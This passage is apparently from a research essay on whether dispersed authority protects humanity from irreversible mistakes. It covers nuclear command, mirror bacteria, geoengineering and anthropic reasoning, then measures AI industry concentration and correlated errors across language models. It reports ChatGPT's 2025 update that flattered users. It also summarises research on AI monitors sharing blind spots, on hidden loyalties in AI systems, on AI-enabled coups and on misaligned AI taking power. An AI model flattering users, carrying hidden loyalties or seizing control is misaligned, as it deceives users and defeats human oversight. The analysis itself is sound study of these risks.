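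The plan had gaps that NASA knew about. *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a history of the Apollo programme, records that early in 1968 scientists outside the government raised doubts about the period after the capsule landed in the Pacific and before the crew entered a sealed trailer. The capsule vented air as it came down, and the crew's hatch had to open at sea. Inside the laboratory, a ruptured glove exposed two technicians to lunar material on 1 August, and on 5 August a leaking steriliser exposed four more. Scoles reports in *Cosmic luck* that 24 workers were exposed in all.

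Scoles was describing research by the historian Dagomar Degroot, who found that experts expected containment to fail while NASA was reassuring the public. IFLScience's *After Returning From the Moon, the Apollo 11 Crew Quarantined* quotes his conclusion that the protocol "looked like a success only because it was not needed". The Moon turned out to be lifeless, and NASA dropped the quarantine from Apollo 15 onwards.

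Most scientists had thought lunar life very unlikely, so the actual risk may have been tiny. Safety depended mainly on that judgement being right, since the quarantine added little protection. NASA could have reduced the risk by sending more robots to fetch samples first, but Kennedy had promised a landing within the decade, and the United States was racing the Soviet Union to the Moon.

### Who can order a nuclear strike

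The Trinity physicists worried about destroying the world by accident, but today a few people could do enormous damage deliberately or because of a false alarm. The US president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons and does not need the agreement of Congress or the defence secretary. The procedure is meant to confirm that the order comes from the president, not to judge whether it is wise. Officers may refuse an illegal order, but during an apparent attack they might have only minutes to decide. The president might have less than ten minutes to decide whether to give the order.

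Russia's president, defence minister and chief of the general staff each have a briefcase for sending launch orders, and outsiders disagree about whether the president can order a launch without the other two. France and Britain each leave the launch decision to one elected leader, while India and Pakistan assign it to councils. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, but only the United States and Russia have enough for the worst scenarios. Each has about 1,700 strategic warheads deployed. The last treaty limiting those two arsenals expired in February 2026.

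An American president can order a missile launch without anyone else's agreement, but at least two officers must act together to carry it out. Below the president, the system is what Sah and Stiglitz call a hierarchy, and it mostly checks for unauthorized launches.

How far the damage would spread depends on soot. Burning cities could send it into the upper atmosphere, above the rain that would normally wash it out, where it would block sunlight and cool the planet for years. In 2022 Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues used estimates of this cooling in models of crops, livestock and fisheries. They calculated that a war between the United States and Russia could starve more than 5 billion people, and one between India and Pakistan more than 2 billion. Countries that took no part in the war would go hungry too, though Australia and New Zealand would do comparatively well.

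The soot estimates are disputed. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos led by Jon Reisner simulated fires after a war between India and Pakistan, and found that too little soot would rise high enough to cause much cooling. Critics replied that the team had assumed too little fuel on the ground. A 2025 report by the US National Academies found large uncertainties at every step, from the choice of targets to the response of food markets. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027. Xia and colleagues assumed that international trade would stop and that people would adapt only in limited ways.

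A nuclear war might not be an irreversible civilizational mistake, since billions of people would survive even on the gloomier estimates. But two presidents can now each start a war that might kill most of humanity, which no emperor could ever do. The independence of nearly 200 other governments would not protect their countries' crops from the loss of sunlight.

### Mirror life and solar geoengineering

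The molecules of living things come in left- and right-handed forms, and all known life uses the same set. Mirror bacteria would use the opposite set. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognize such bacteria and that natural predators might be unable to eat them, so they could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop them. The scientists recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria without strong evidence that it would be safe.

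Kate Adamala, one of the 38, had been working towards a mirror cell but stopped. In February 2025, researchers and funders at a conference on the future of biotechnology backed the call for restraint, and scientists met in Paris that June to discuss where the limits should be. Their proposals would still allow individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and may be useful as medicines.

Scientists coordinated to refrain from creating mirror bacteria before anyone was able to create them. They thought doing so was probably at least a decade away and would take a large investment, which made it easy to agree. No company was selling a product that depended on mirror bacteria, and many of the few people with the right skills had signed the warning. However, the restraint is mostly voluntary, and it will be harder to maintain if the work becomes easy enough for people who never agreed to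 refrain.

Solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, has attracted investors. The best-studied proposal is to spread fine particles in the upper atmosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. Cost estimates start at a few billion dollars a year, which many governments and a few individuals could afford. The cooling could reduce heatwaves and ice melt, but it would reach every country and might change rainfall in ways that help some regions and harm others.

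In October 2025 Stardust, a company founded by former Israeli government scientists, announced it had raised $60 million to develop reflective particles and the equipment to spread them. It planned to begin tests in April 2026, using particles that would stay inside an aircraft. The company says it would deploy its system only at the request of governments. A smaller American company, Make Sunsets, has been releasing reflective gas from balloons since 2022 and selling "cooling credits". Its releases are far too small to affect the climate. Mexico announced a ban after the company launched balloons there, and in April 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency demanded information about its activities.

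One government's ban does not protect its people if another government hires the company. The most eager sponsor could set the temperature for everyone, or two sponsors could try to set different ones. But geoengineering may be easier to stop than mirror life. Particles fall out of the upper atmosphere within a year or two, so people could end a small, early programme if it went badly. A large programme would be harder to end, because the warming it had offset would return quickly. Mirror bacteria would reproduce, so people might be unable to stop them at any stage. Refusing geoengineering would also do harm if warming became severe, while the world loses little by doing without mirror bacteria.

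### What survival proves

Humanity's survival through all these episodes does not show that the risks were small, because people can never find in their own past a catastrophe that would have prevented them from existing. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called the resulting gap in the record the "anthropic shadow".

Suppose 100 planets each face a 50% chance of a giant asteroid impact, and an impact kills everyone nine times out of ten. Fifty planets escape, and five of the other fifty have survivors. Of the 55 planets with anyone left alive, only five have a crater. Judging by those craters, the inhabitants of the 55 planets would put the chance of an impact at 9%, although it was really 50%.

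The philosopher Teruji Thomas denies that the shadow biases people's estimates in this way. People who use all their evidence must include the fact that they are alive, which is more likely if the risks were low. In a second imaginary group of 100 planets, impacts strike only 9% and kill nobody. This safer group has about 91 inhabited planets without a crater, while the dangerous group has only 50. Someone on such a planet, chosen without regard to group, has about a 65% chance of being in the safer one. The difference comes from how many planets are still inhabited, since about 91% of the inhabited planets in each group have no crater.

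The dispute is therefore about whether people may count their own existence as evidence or must take it for granted. The philosopher John Leslie's example of a firing squad makes the first view attractive. A prisoner who survives fifty expert marksmen should suspect that they meant to miss, even though only a survivor could wonder about it. The prisoner was alive before the shots, as people were before the Trinity test in 1945, so survival seems to count as evidence about risks taken in recorded history. The question is less clear for events that shaped whether humans evolved at all.

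A longer record of survival is stronger evidence that the risk is low. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used the survival of *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years to set upper limits on the annual risk of extinction from natural causes. If the annual risk is a constant μ, the chance of surviving T years is about e^(−μT). At a risk of one in 14,000 a year, humanity would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting this long, so they could almost rule out anything higher. At one in 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten, so the true risk is probably lower than that. They also tested for distortion from the anthropic shadow and concluded that it was unlikely to affect these limits.

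The same formula yields very little for the 81 years since 1945.

| Supposed risk of extinction each year | Chance of surviving 200,000 years | Chance of surviving 81 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 | less than 1 in a million | 99.4% |
| 1 in 87,000 | 10% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | practically none | 44% |
| 1 in 35 | practically none | 10% |

An annual risk of one in a hundred would probably destroy humanity within a century or so, yet humanity would still have had an almost even chance of surviving the nuclear age so far. The much longer record of human survival can't show whether the risk is that high, because nobody faced nuclear weapons or engineered organisms during nearly all of it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues state that their limits do not apply to risks of human origin. The risk has also changed from year to year, so the 81 years of the nuclear age can't be treated as repeats of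 a single experiment.

Physicists made a related mistake about the collider at Brookhaven, near New York, which began smashing heavy nuclei together in 2000. Some people feared that it might create a particle that would convert the whole Earth into a strange form of matter. Cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. This is better evidence than Earth's own survival, since people could have lived to see stars destroyed. Two groups used the cosmic-ray evidence to calculate upper limits on the risk, and one presented its limit of about one in 50 million as showing that the collider was safe.

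Kent replied that such a limit is only an upper bound on the risk. It allows an expected loss of up to 120 lives, and the other group's most cautious limit, one in 100,000, allows up to 60,000. The second group withdrew its claim that the limits alone were reassuring, and relied on theoretical reasons to think the particle could not exist. Kent proposed that society agree on an acceptable level of risk before anyone plans an experiment, and that people with no stake in the experiment help judge it.

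### Limited power or dispersed authority?

In the nuclear tests and the Moon landing, one government decided for everyone and no other could stop it. The air did not catch fire because the bomb was far too weak to ignite it, and the artificial radiation belt faded because the atmosphere slowly absorbed its electrons. The Moon landing brought no disease to Earth because the Moon had no germs. Other governments' freedom to choose differently did not affect any of these outcomes. The first two fit the view that humanity survived because nobody had enough power to destroy it, while the third depended on luck, since the Moon happened to be harmless.

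Rivalry also encouraged these risks. Fear of Germany sped up work on the first bomb, and competition with the Soviet Union motivated both Starfish Prime and the Moon landing. A single world government would have had less reason to hurry, but it might also have silenced people like Lovell or kept its own quarantine failures secret forever.

The best test of the two explanations would be an actor with the power to ruin the world and no rivals. The United States came closest between 1945 and 1949, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. But it had only about 50 bombs in 1948, too few to threaten all of humanity, and by the time it had thousands, the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons too. American restraint in those years is therefore not evidence that an unrivalled power would be safe or that rivals kept the world safe.

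Since then, the threat of retaliation may have prevented a deliberate nuclear war, which would be a benefit of divided power. But this mechanism differs from the brake hypothesis, which depends on mistakes staying where they were made, because retaliation deters by making one side's mistake fatal to both. The threat of retaliation also works poorly against false alarms, and every additional nuclear state adds another place where one can occur.

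Before 1945, rulers and projects lacked tools powerful enough to destroy humanity. That is enough to explain why none did, and dispersed authority adds little to the explanation. Dispersed authority explains more about smaller disasters, where the tools could kill a large share of a population and people on one side of a border were spared, as happened in the two Samoas.

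## Measurements of how uniform and concentrated AI already is

The United States could carry out the Starfish Prime nuclear test alone because it had both the bomb and the rocket. Few organizations can build the most capable AI systems, so a single organization might also affect everyone. But the number of organizations, like the number of kingdoms in Hume's medieval Europe, is a poor guide to how independent their errors are, so the two need to be measured separately.

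### How few organizations lead

Developers need computing power to train AI models and to run them for users. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated how much five leading developers were using at the end of 2025. It used the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, as the unit.

| Developer | Best estimate | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
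| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

No developer was far ahead of the rest. Epoch AI put OpenAI's share of the world's AI computing power at 10–15% and the five developers' combined share at probably under half. It expects the top developers' share to grow, perhaps by a lot within a few years. Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, so the ranking may already have changed.

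Ownership of AI computing power is more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the computing power they use. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, and Google is also its competitor. A cloud company could therefore hold back a developer that looks independent in the table. Two governments also have authority over most of the industry. Poleg finds in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* that the United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train the leading models in one large database.

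The chips come from even fewer suppliers. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) reports that Nvidia makes about 91% of the AI chips mentioned in research papers. That figure probably overstates Nvidia's share of actual use, since the largest developers publish less of their work and Google relies heavily on chips it designs itself. The total computing power of Google's chip shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

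OpenAI has around one billion users, or about one person in eight. A change to ChatGPT can reach many of them within days. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and praise their bad ideas. Users noticed at once, and OpenAI withdrew the update within the week. CrowdStrike's faulty update also spread widely and was noticed quickly, but it was much harder to undo because people had to repair computers by hand.

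### Rivals and open-weight models

No company has kept the lead for long. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI each held first place between March 2024 and March 2025. This turnover makes it harder for any one company to dictate terms, although the lead stayed within a small group.

Customers can also avoid these companies by using an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the model's numerical weights for anyone to download, run and modify. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the strongest open-weight model on its tests of hacking ability and matched the best closed models of six or seven months earlier.

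*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (Smalley, 2026) reports that an investigation by two US House committees found that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor, had used Chinese open-weight models for tasks such as customer assistance and programming. The report on that investigation, by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, describes such use as widespread but hard to track. It attributes the models' popularity to their low cost, how easily companies can adapt them, and performance close to that of the best models. Revenue is a poor measure of how widely these models are used, because anyone can download the weights. China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

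The committee chairmen regard all this as a security risk and compare it to American networks' reliance on Huawei equipment, which took years and billions of dollars to remove. For the brake hypothesis, the same facts are partly reassuring, because a company that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever happens to the developer, and nobody can send a faulty update to every copy overnight. However, a hidden flaw could last for years, because there is also no way to repair every copy.

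The chairmen also claim that much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities extracted from American models. If they are right, the additional suppliers may add less variety than one would expect from their number, because a model trained on another model's answers can pick up the other model's mistakes.

### Algorithmic monoculture

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021), which predates the current models, considers two firms hiring from the same applicants. An algorithm ranks the applicants more accurately than either firm's recruiters do, so each firm has a reason to use it. But when both use it, they overlook the same good people, and together they can end up with worse employees than if each had relied on its own recruiters. Similarly, each seed firm that adopted Texas cytoplasm made a sensible choice, but together those choices left the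 whole crop vulnerable.

How much society loses from monoculture depends on the market. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a related hiring model and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Neither model includes the possibility of ruin, and a bad hire is a small, reversible loss.

In 2021 the worry was that many firms would buy the same algorithm. Since then, researchers have asked whether different companies' language models also behave like one algorithm.

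### Shared errors and shared success

Two good models often agree simply because both are usually right. Suppose each answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 81 questions and both wrong on one, so their results match on 82. Someone who saw only the 82% might mistake the models for near copies.

The number of questions that both models get wrong is more informative, but it depends on how hard the questions are. In the middle column below, both models always answer 80 easy questions correctly, and each has a 50% chance of answering each of the 20 hard ones correctly. The models still have nothing else in common.

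| Out of 100 questions | Unrelated errors, equally hard questions | Unrelated errors, 20 hard questions | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81 | 85 | 90 |
| Only one right | 18 | 10 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 5 | 10 |

Hard questions alone raise the number of joint failures from one to five. On a multiple-choice test, researchers can also check whether two models that are both wrong chose the same wrong answer. With three wrong options, the models would match a third of the time by chance.

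*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of 71 models on about 14,000 questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. For 349 models on a second set of about 12,000 questions, most with ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design made more similar errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Models from different companies can therefore share a source that a list of companies doesn't show.

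Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models with a different measure. They compared models of similar ability from different developers and found that the more capable groups made more similar mistakes. The measure takes how often two models agree, subtracts the agreement expected from their accuracy, and accounts for each model's confidence in each option.

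Even with this trend, better models can fail together less often. If two models each get 30% of questions wrong and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, both are wrong on about 13%. If they improve until each gets 5% wrong, and the correlation rises to 0.5, both are wrong on fewer than 3%. However, the second model then catches a smaller share of the first one's mistakes.

### Does difficulty explain the overlap?

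Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested whether hard questions explain the similarity between models, the possibility in the middle column of the table. They estimated each question's difficulty from how many models got it wrong, then looked for similarity that difficulty could not explain. In the smaller of two collections of models, most of the apparent monoculture disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative. In the larger one, some monoculture remained, and the models formed groups that seemed to reflect who had made them and how.

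But this correction can hide the similarity it is meant to isolate. If every model has the same blind spot, they all fail the same questions, and the method classifies those questions as hard. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with OpenAI's models, which looked independent until the researchers added models from other companies for comparison.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) instead measured a question's difficulty by how much people disagreed on it. Nine models from seven families decided, for example, whether one sentence followed from another, and the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39 on the main set of questions. When the errors of n voters have an average correlation of r, the voters carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent voters. The nine models were therefore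 equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters, and adding more models with the same correlation would never raise that number above 2.6. The same formula gives between 4.0 and 5.8 for human annotators, depending on the questions.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such case on average. Difficulty explained only 7% of the gap in accuracy between the panel and independent voters, though this rose to as much as about a third with finer categories and other questions. Kohli reaches a different conclusion from Jo and colleagues partly because they define difficulty differently. When people find a question easy but every model gets it wrong, Kohli counts it as a shared error, while Jo and colleagues count it as a hard question.

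The test format can also create false patterns. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters. This pattern depended mostly on one small model.

Questions without answer options avoid that problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including leading models of mid-2026. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), while the correlations between pairs of models predicted only about seven such failures. Seventeen is a small number, and an incorrect official answer would also look like a failure by every model. But Chen's main point is mathematical and holds for any data. Two groups of models can have the same accuracy and the same correlations between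 pairs, yet differ in how often every model fails at once.

Models can share a failure because the problem is too hard for all of them or because they have a common habit. The difference matters to someone trying to prevent the failure, since different training might remove a habit, whereas a problem beyond every model's ability needs better models or human help. Protection from ruin depends more directly on whether anyone gets the answer right. If the ten farming regions each ask a different model about the new crop and all ten models are wrong, the regions starve whatever the cause of the error.

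Forecasting resembles that kind of decision more than taking an exam does. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. Earlier studies of people, which used different questions, typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

### Similar answers to open questions

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied more than 70 models and gave detailed results for 25, each of which answered 100 open-ended requests 50 times. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how close the lists were. Two models' answers to the same request were on average 71% to 82% similar, depending on the pair, while answers to unrelated requests were 10–20% similar. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

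Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated requests are a poor comparison, since any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. They instead compared pairs of the original answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request. A typical pair scored about 70%, and between 20% and 32% of pairs scored above 80%. In one test, 61% of Jiang and colleagues' same-request pairs scored above 80%, so a real but smaller effect remained.

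The reanalysis still found the river metaphor in 90% of the original answers about time, and in 81% of new ones from 15 more recent models. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study measured how often they would do so if asked. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but gave up because they suspected most participants had used AI.

Rewording the request made the answers more varied by several measures. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 34%, although the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise. Some of the sameness therefore comes from how people use the models. Similarly, in He and colleagues' map game, one added sentence spread out the AI agents' opening moves.

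### From similar answers to shared decisions

Most tests of AI similarity use exam questions or writing tasks, but reading similar metaphors does not mean that people have made the same decision. Shared errors would threaten civilization only if many institutions acted on the models' advice, the shared mistake were ruinous, and people discovered it too late to change course. None of these studies measures these conditions. Researchers would need to know which decisions governments, banks and laboratories leave to AI, how often every available model fails on those tasks, and how quickly users could return to another method.

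The ten regions illustrate the possible risk if those conditions held. Suppose each region relies on a different model with a 10% chance of recommending the ruinous crop. Suppose also that the models' errors have a correlation of 0.39, as in Kohli's panel, because there is a 39% chance that all ten give the same advice and they otherwise err independently. The chance that all ten regions choose the ruinous crop is then 3.9%, compared with one in ten billion if the models always erred independently. Chen's result implies that another cause could produce the same correlation but a different risk.

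Financial markets show an early sign that similar answers from AI can lead to similar actions. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) describes language models that tend to recommend the same trades even when researchers ask each one separately. It also cites evidence that orders for shares in hard-to-assess companies became more one-sided after ChatGPT's launch, as would be expected if traders were relying on the same models. Other changes in the market could have had the same effect, and even large trading losses need not endanger humanity.

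AI that checks other AI can lead to large consequences more directly. Developers already use models to grade answers, select training data and watch for bad behaviour in deployed systems. A checker that shares a model's blind spot will approve the resulting mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. In Kohli's main test, when all nine models on the panel agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas unanimous verdicts from nine independent judges of the same ability would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

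Using a model from one family to check a model from another may help less than one would hope. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, reading the models' internal activity as well as their answers. With one method of reading that activity, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method it rose slightly. Differences in the models' accuracy mattered at least as much as whether they came from different families.

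A less accurate model can be the better choice for checking another model's answers if its errors are different enough. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies on one test, but only 0.07 between leading models and a group of open-weight ones. Suppose a leading model is wrong 10% of the time. With a correlation of 0.42, it and a second, equally accurate leading model would both be wrong on 4.8% of all questions. With a correlation of 0.07, it and an open-weight model that is wrong 25% of the time would both be wrong on only 3.4%, though the open-weight model would also raise many more false alarms.

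## Scenario studies of AI-enabled centralization

When many AI models share a blind spot, separate institutions can make the same mistake even though each still decides for itself. AI might also reduce the number of people who make decisions. Nobody has seen that happen on a scale that would put humanity under one authority, so studies of it work out what would follow if AI gained certain abilities and people used them in certain ways.

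*Extreme power concentration*, published by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes a typical scenario. In 2029 a fictional American company, Apex AI, automates AI research. Competitors follow within months, and the US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a nine-member council on which Apex holds three seats. By 2032 AI companies supply most federal tax revenue. The council relies on Apex's systems for forecasts, security and advice, which slightly favor Apex in ways that weaker models can't detect. By 2035 a few executives steer every major decision without having staged a coup.

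### Rulers who need fewer people

Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and taxpayers, any of whom might refuse. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained President Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. The political scientist Naunihal Singh found that soldiers in a coup mostly try to join the side they expect to win. A small group can therefore succeed by looking unstoppable, but it still has to persuade most other troops to stay out of the way.

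Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that AI could make such persuasion unnecessary. A head of state might have military AI systems built to obey one person instead of the law. A developer might build hidden loyalties into systems that otherwise behave normally, or a few insiders might keep the most capable AI to themselves. 80,000 Hours adds that hidden loyalties could pass from one generation of AI to the next if existing systems help train their successors.

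Suppose an illegal order needs twenty officers to carry it out, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing. All twenty comply only about 12% of the time. If twenty copies of one AI system do the same jobs, with the same 10% chance of refusing, they all comply or all refuse, so the order succeeds 90% of the time. But copies that refused illegal orders 99% of the time would be a better safeguard than the officers, so the result depends heavily on how developers train such systems and who can check their work. Real officers watch one another, which makes their refusals less independent than in this example.

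This route requires AI that can fight, police and administer with little human help, and armed forces willing to deploy it widely. The flaw in the chain of command, or the hidden loyalty, must also go undetected in testing. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies today, and a group that captured one government would still face all the others. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* (2026) argues more narrowly that an existing model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which the company at first judged too dangerous for public release, reduces the number of people needed for targeted disruption, though disrupting a government takes far less than replacing one.

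Governments and companies could also become less economically dependent on workers. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Governments also have an incentive to keep their citizens healthy and educated, because productive workers pay taxes. If AI companies supplied most of the revenue, that incentive would weaken and a general strike would cost the government little. Officials would still face elections but could more easily neglect voters between them.

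A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that plotters who relied on AI to seize a country would have few humans left to control the AI. If it were misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its makers had not intended, it could take power for itself and become the final decision-maker.

### A temporary lead that becomes permanent

Automated AI research might also produce an "intelligence explosion", in which better AI speeds up the development of even better AI. If one developer is three months ahead of another on the same path, the size of its advantage depends on how fast both are progressing.

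| Time for capability to double | Leader's advantage from a three-month lead |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 8 times |
| Half a month | 64 times |

If progress slows back to one doubling a year, the second developer completes the same fast stretch three months later and the leader's advantage returns to 1.2 times. The leader would therefore have to turn a brief advantage into a lasting one, perhaps by sabotaging competitors or disarming other states.

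*AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organization that studies the arrival of advanced AI, describes one way AI could centralize power. The board of the project that builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the obvious candidate to decide what the AGI should obey. If AGI then led quickly to far more capable systems, the project might be able to automate over 99% of the economy, raise an army and prevent anyone else from building similar AI. Its board would become a world government in practice, even if nobody had planned one. Forethought calls this scenario speculative. It depends on AI progress being very fast, continuing for long enough, and needing little from companies or countries outside the project.

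A private company is the least likely to get that far, because its own government has much more force and can take it over. A national project has no government above it, but other countries could threaten war or withhold chip-making equipment unless they received a copy of the AI. A coalition that included the main chip suppliers would be harder to threaten. Sharing control among several governments could therefore add checks inside the project but remove some outside it.

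A country could also pull ahead through growth alone. No country now produces more than about a quarter of the world's output. If a country with that share doubled its output every year while the rest of the world grew by 3% a year, it would produce 99% of the total after about nine years. At 30% growth a year, it would take about 24 years, which would give other countries considerable time to copy, buy or steal the technology.

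### Institutions enforced by AI

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill describes death as a "natural brake" on the persistence of values and power structures. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman discuss death and other factors that have kept governments from lasting, and explain why AGI might remove those factors.

| What ended or changed regimes | Example | How AI might remove it |
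|---|---|---|
| Death of the ruler | Soviet terror eased after Stalin died | AI could keep applying a dead leader's wishes, or help medicine end ageing |
| Revolt | Romania's army turned on Ceaușescu in 1989 | Automated soldiers and police could replace people who might refuse |
| Drift in values and technology | Printing helped Protestantism spread | AI could preserve fixed values, and the regime could halt disruptive research |
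| Outside rivals | Nazi Germany's "thousand-year" state lasted 12 years | A world government would have none |

MacAskill describes how a dominant power could make a constitution permanent. It would train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, then give the AGI authority over every military and police system. It would store copies of the AGI in many places so that no accident could destroy them all. As later systems learned and changed, the power could reload the original AGI to check them, which MacAskill compares to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

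Finnveden and colleagues suggest that AI systems could vote to cancel out random changes in their values. If each of five systems independently misreads a rule 1% of the time, a majority will misread it only about once in 100,000 cases. But voting can't correct mistakes that all the systems share, and current models share many. Finnveden and colleagues also consider a harsher remedy, in which a cautious institution keeps its AI away from any argument or situation that might change the AI's judgement, even if that ends progress in philosophy.

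Finnveden and colleagues define a feature of the world as locked in once its long-run outcome, previously uncertain, has become much more predictable. Under this definition, a feature can be locked in even if a ruler could still change it, as long as the ruler is very unlikely to want to. They mainly argue that AGI would make lock-in feasible, and say little about how likely anyone is to attempt it. They are confident that an institution could preserve its values as data and that a dominant institution could defend itself, but less sure that its AI would stay faithful to those values. If people keep building stronger AI without solving that problem, Finnveden and colleagues think the probable result is rule by misaligned AI rather than a return to ordinary politics.

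Evidence on how much leaders' deaths matter is mixed. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in communist Russia and China, but Anders Sandberg estimated that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power only about four years longer. Both can be right, since a change of leader may transform a regime's policies even if most dictators lose power in other ways. If death, revolt, drift and invasion each had a 1% chance of ending a regime in any year, the regime would last about 25 years on average. Removing death would extend that only to about 33 years, and making the regime permanent would require removing nearly all the causes.

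A regime might secure its power gradually, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". Leaders who can secure power for 10 years use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40. Ten such stages would last 10,230 years, but if each had a 90% chance of success, the regime would have only a 35% chance of completing them all. If the 10% chance of failure instead halved at every stage, the regime would have about an 81% chance of lasting indefinitely. The argument holds only if leaders become safer faster than new dangers appear, which has no clear historical precedent.

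If a world regime became locked in, its mistakes would be much harder to reverse. No neighbouring state could intervene, as Vietnam did in Cambodia, and the regime's officials might be AI systems built to keep it running.

Several powers could also become locked in together. MacAskill notes that if defending territory became much easier than attacking it, a balance of power might last indefinitely. States would still differ from one another, but the people inside them would lose a way out. Some permanence could be valuable, such as a lasting ban on weapons that could destroy civilization or a guarantee that people can always vote to change course.

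### One AI project or several

The most direct argument about centralization is in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), where Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine a plan to merge Western (mostly American) AGI development into a single project, or to close every project except the leading one. They call the answer very unclear, but their best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good.

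A single project would end the race between Western companies, which might otherwise neglect safety to stay ahead. Hadshar and Davidson think regulation could achieve some of the same benefit, and that competition also gives companies a reason to examine one another's systems and develop safer ones. The effect on relations with China is harder to predict. Combining American computing power could create a larger lead and leave time to slow down later, but China might respond by centralizing too, and pausing a project founded to beat China would be politically difficult.

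The effect of centralization on security is also disputed. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the government, but it would be a more tempting target. A critic of Hadshar and Davidson supposed that thieves had a 50% chance of stealing a single project's AI. If the thieves instead divided their effort among three projects, with a 33% chance at each, they would succeed at least once about 70% of the time. Hadshar and Davidson replied that they doubted a single project would have fewer staff who could leak secrets, since a national effort might hire many more people than the companies it replaced.

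Concentrated power is the deciding factor in Hadshar and Davidson's judgement. With several projects, experts at one can expose wrongdoing or hidden loyalties at another, and competition pushes all of them to sell good AI to everyone else. A single project could adopt rules with similar aims, but Hadshar and Davidson ask what would make it follow those rules once it was powerful enough to ignore them.

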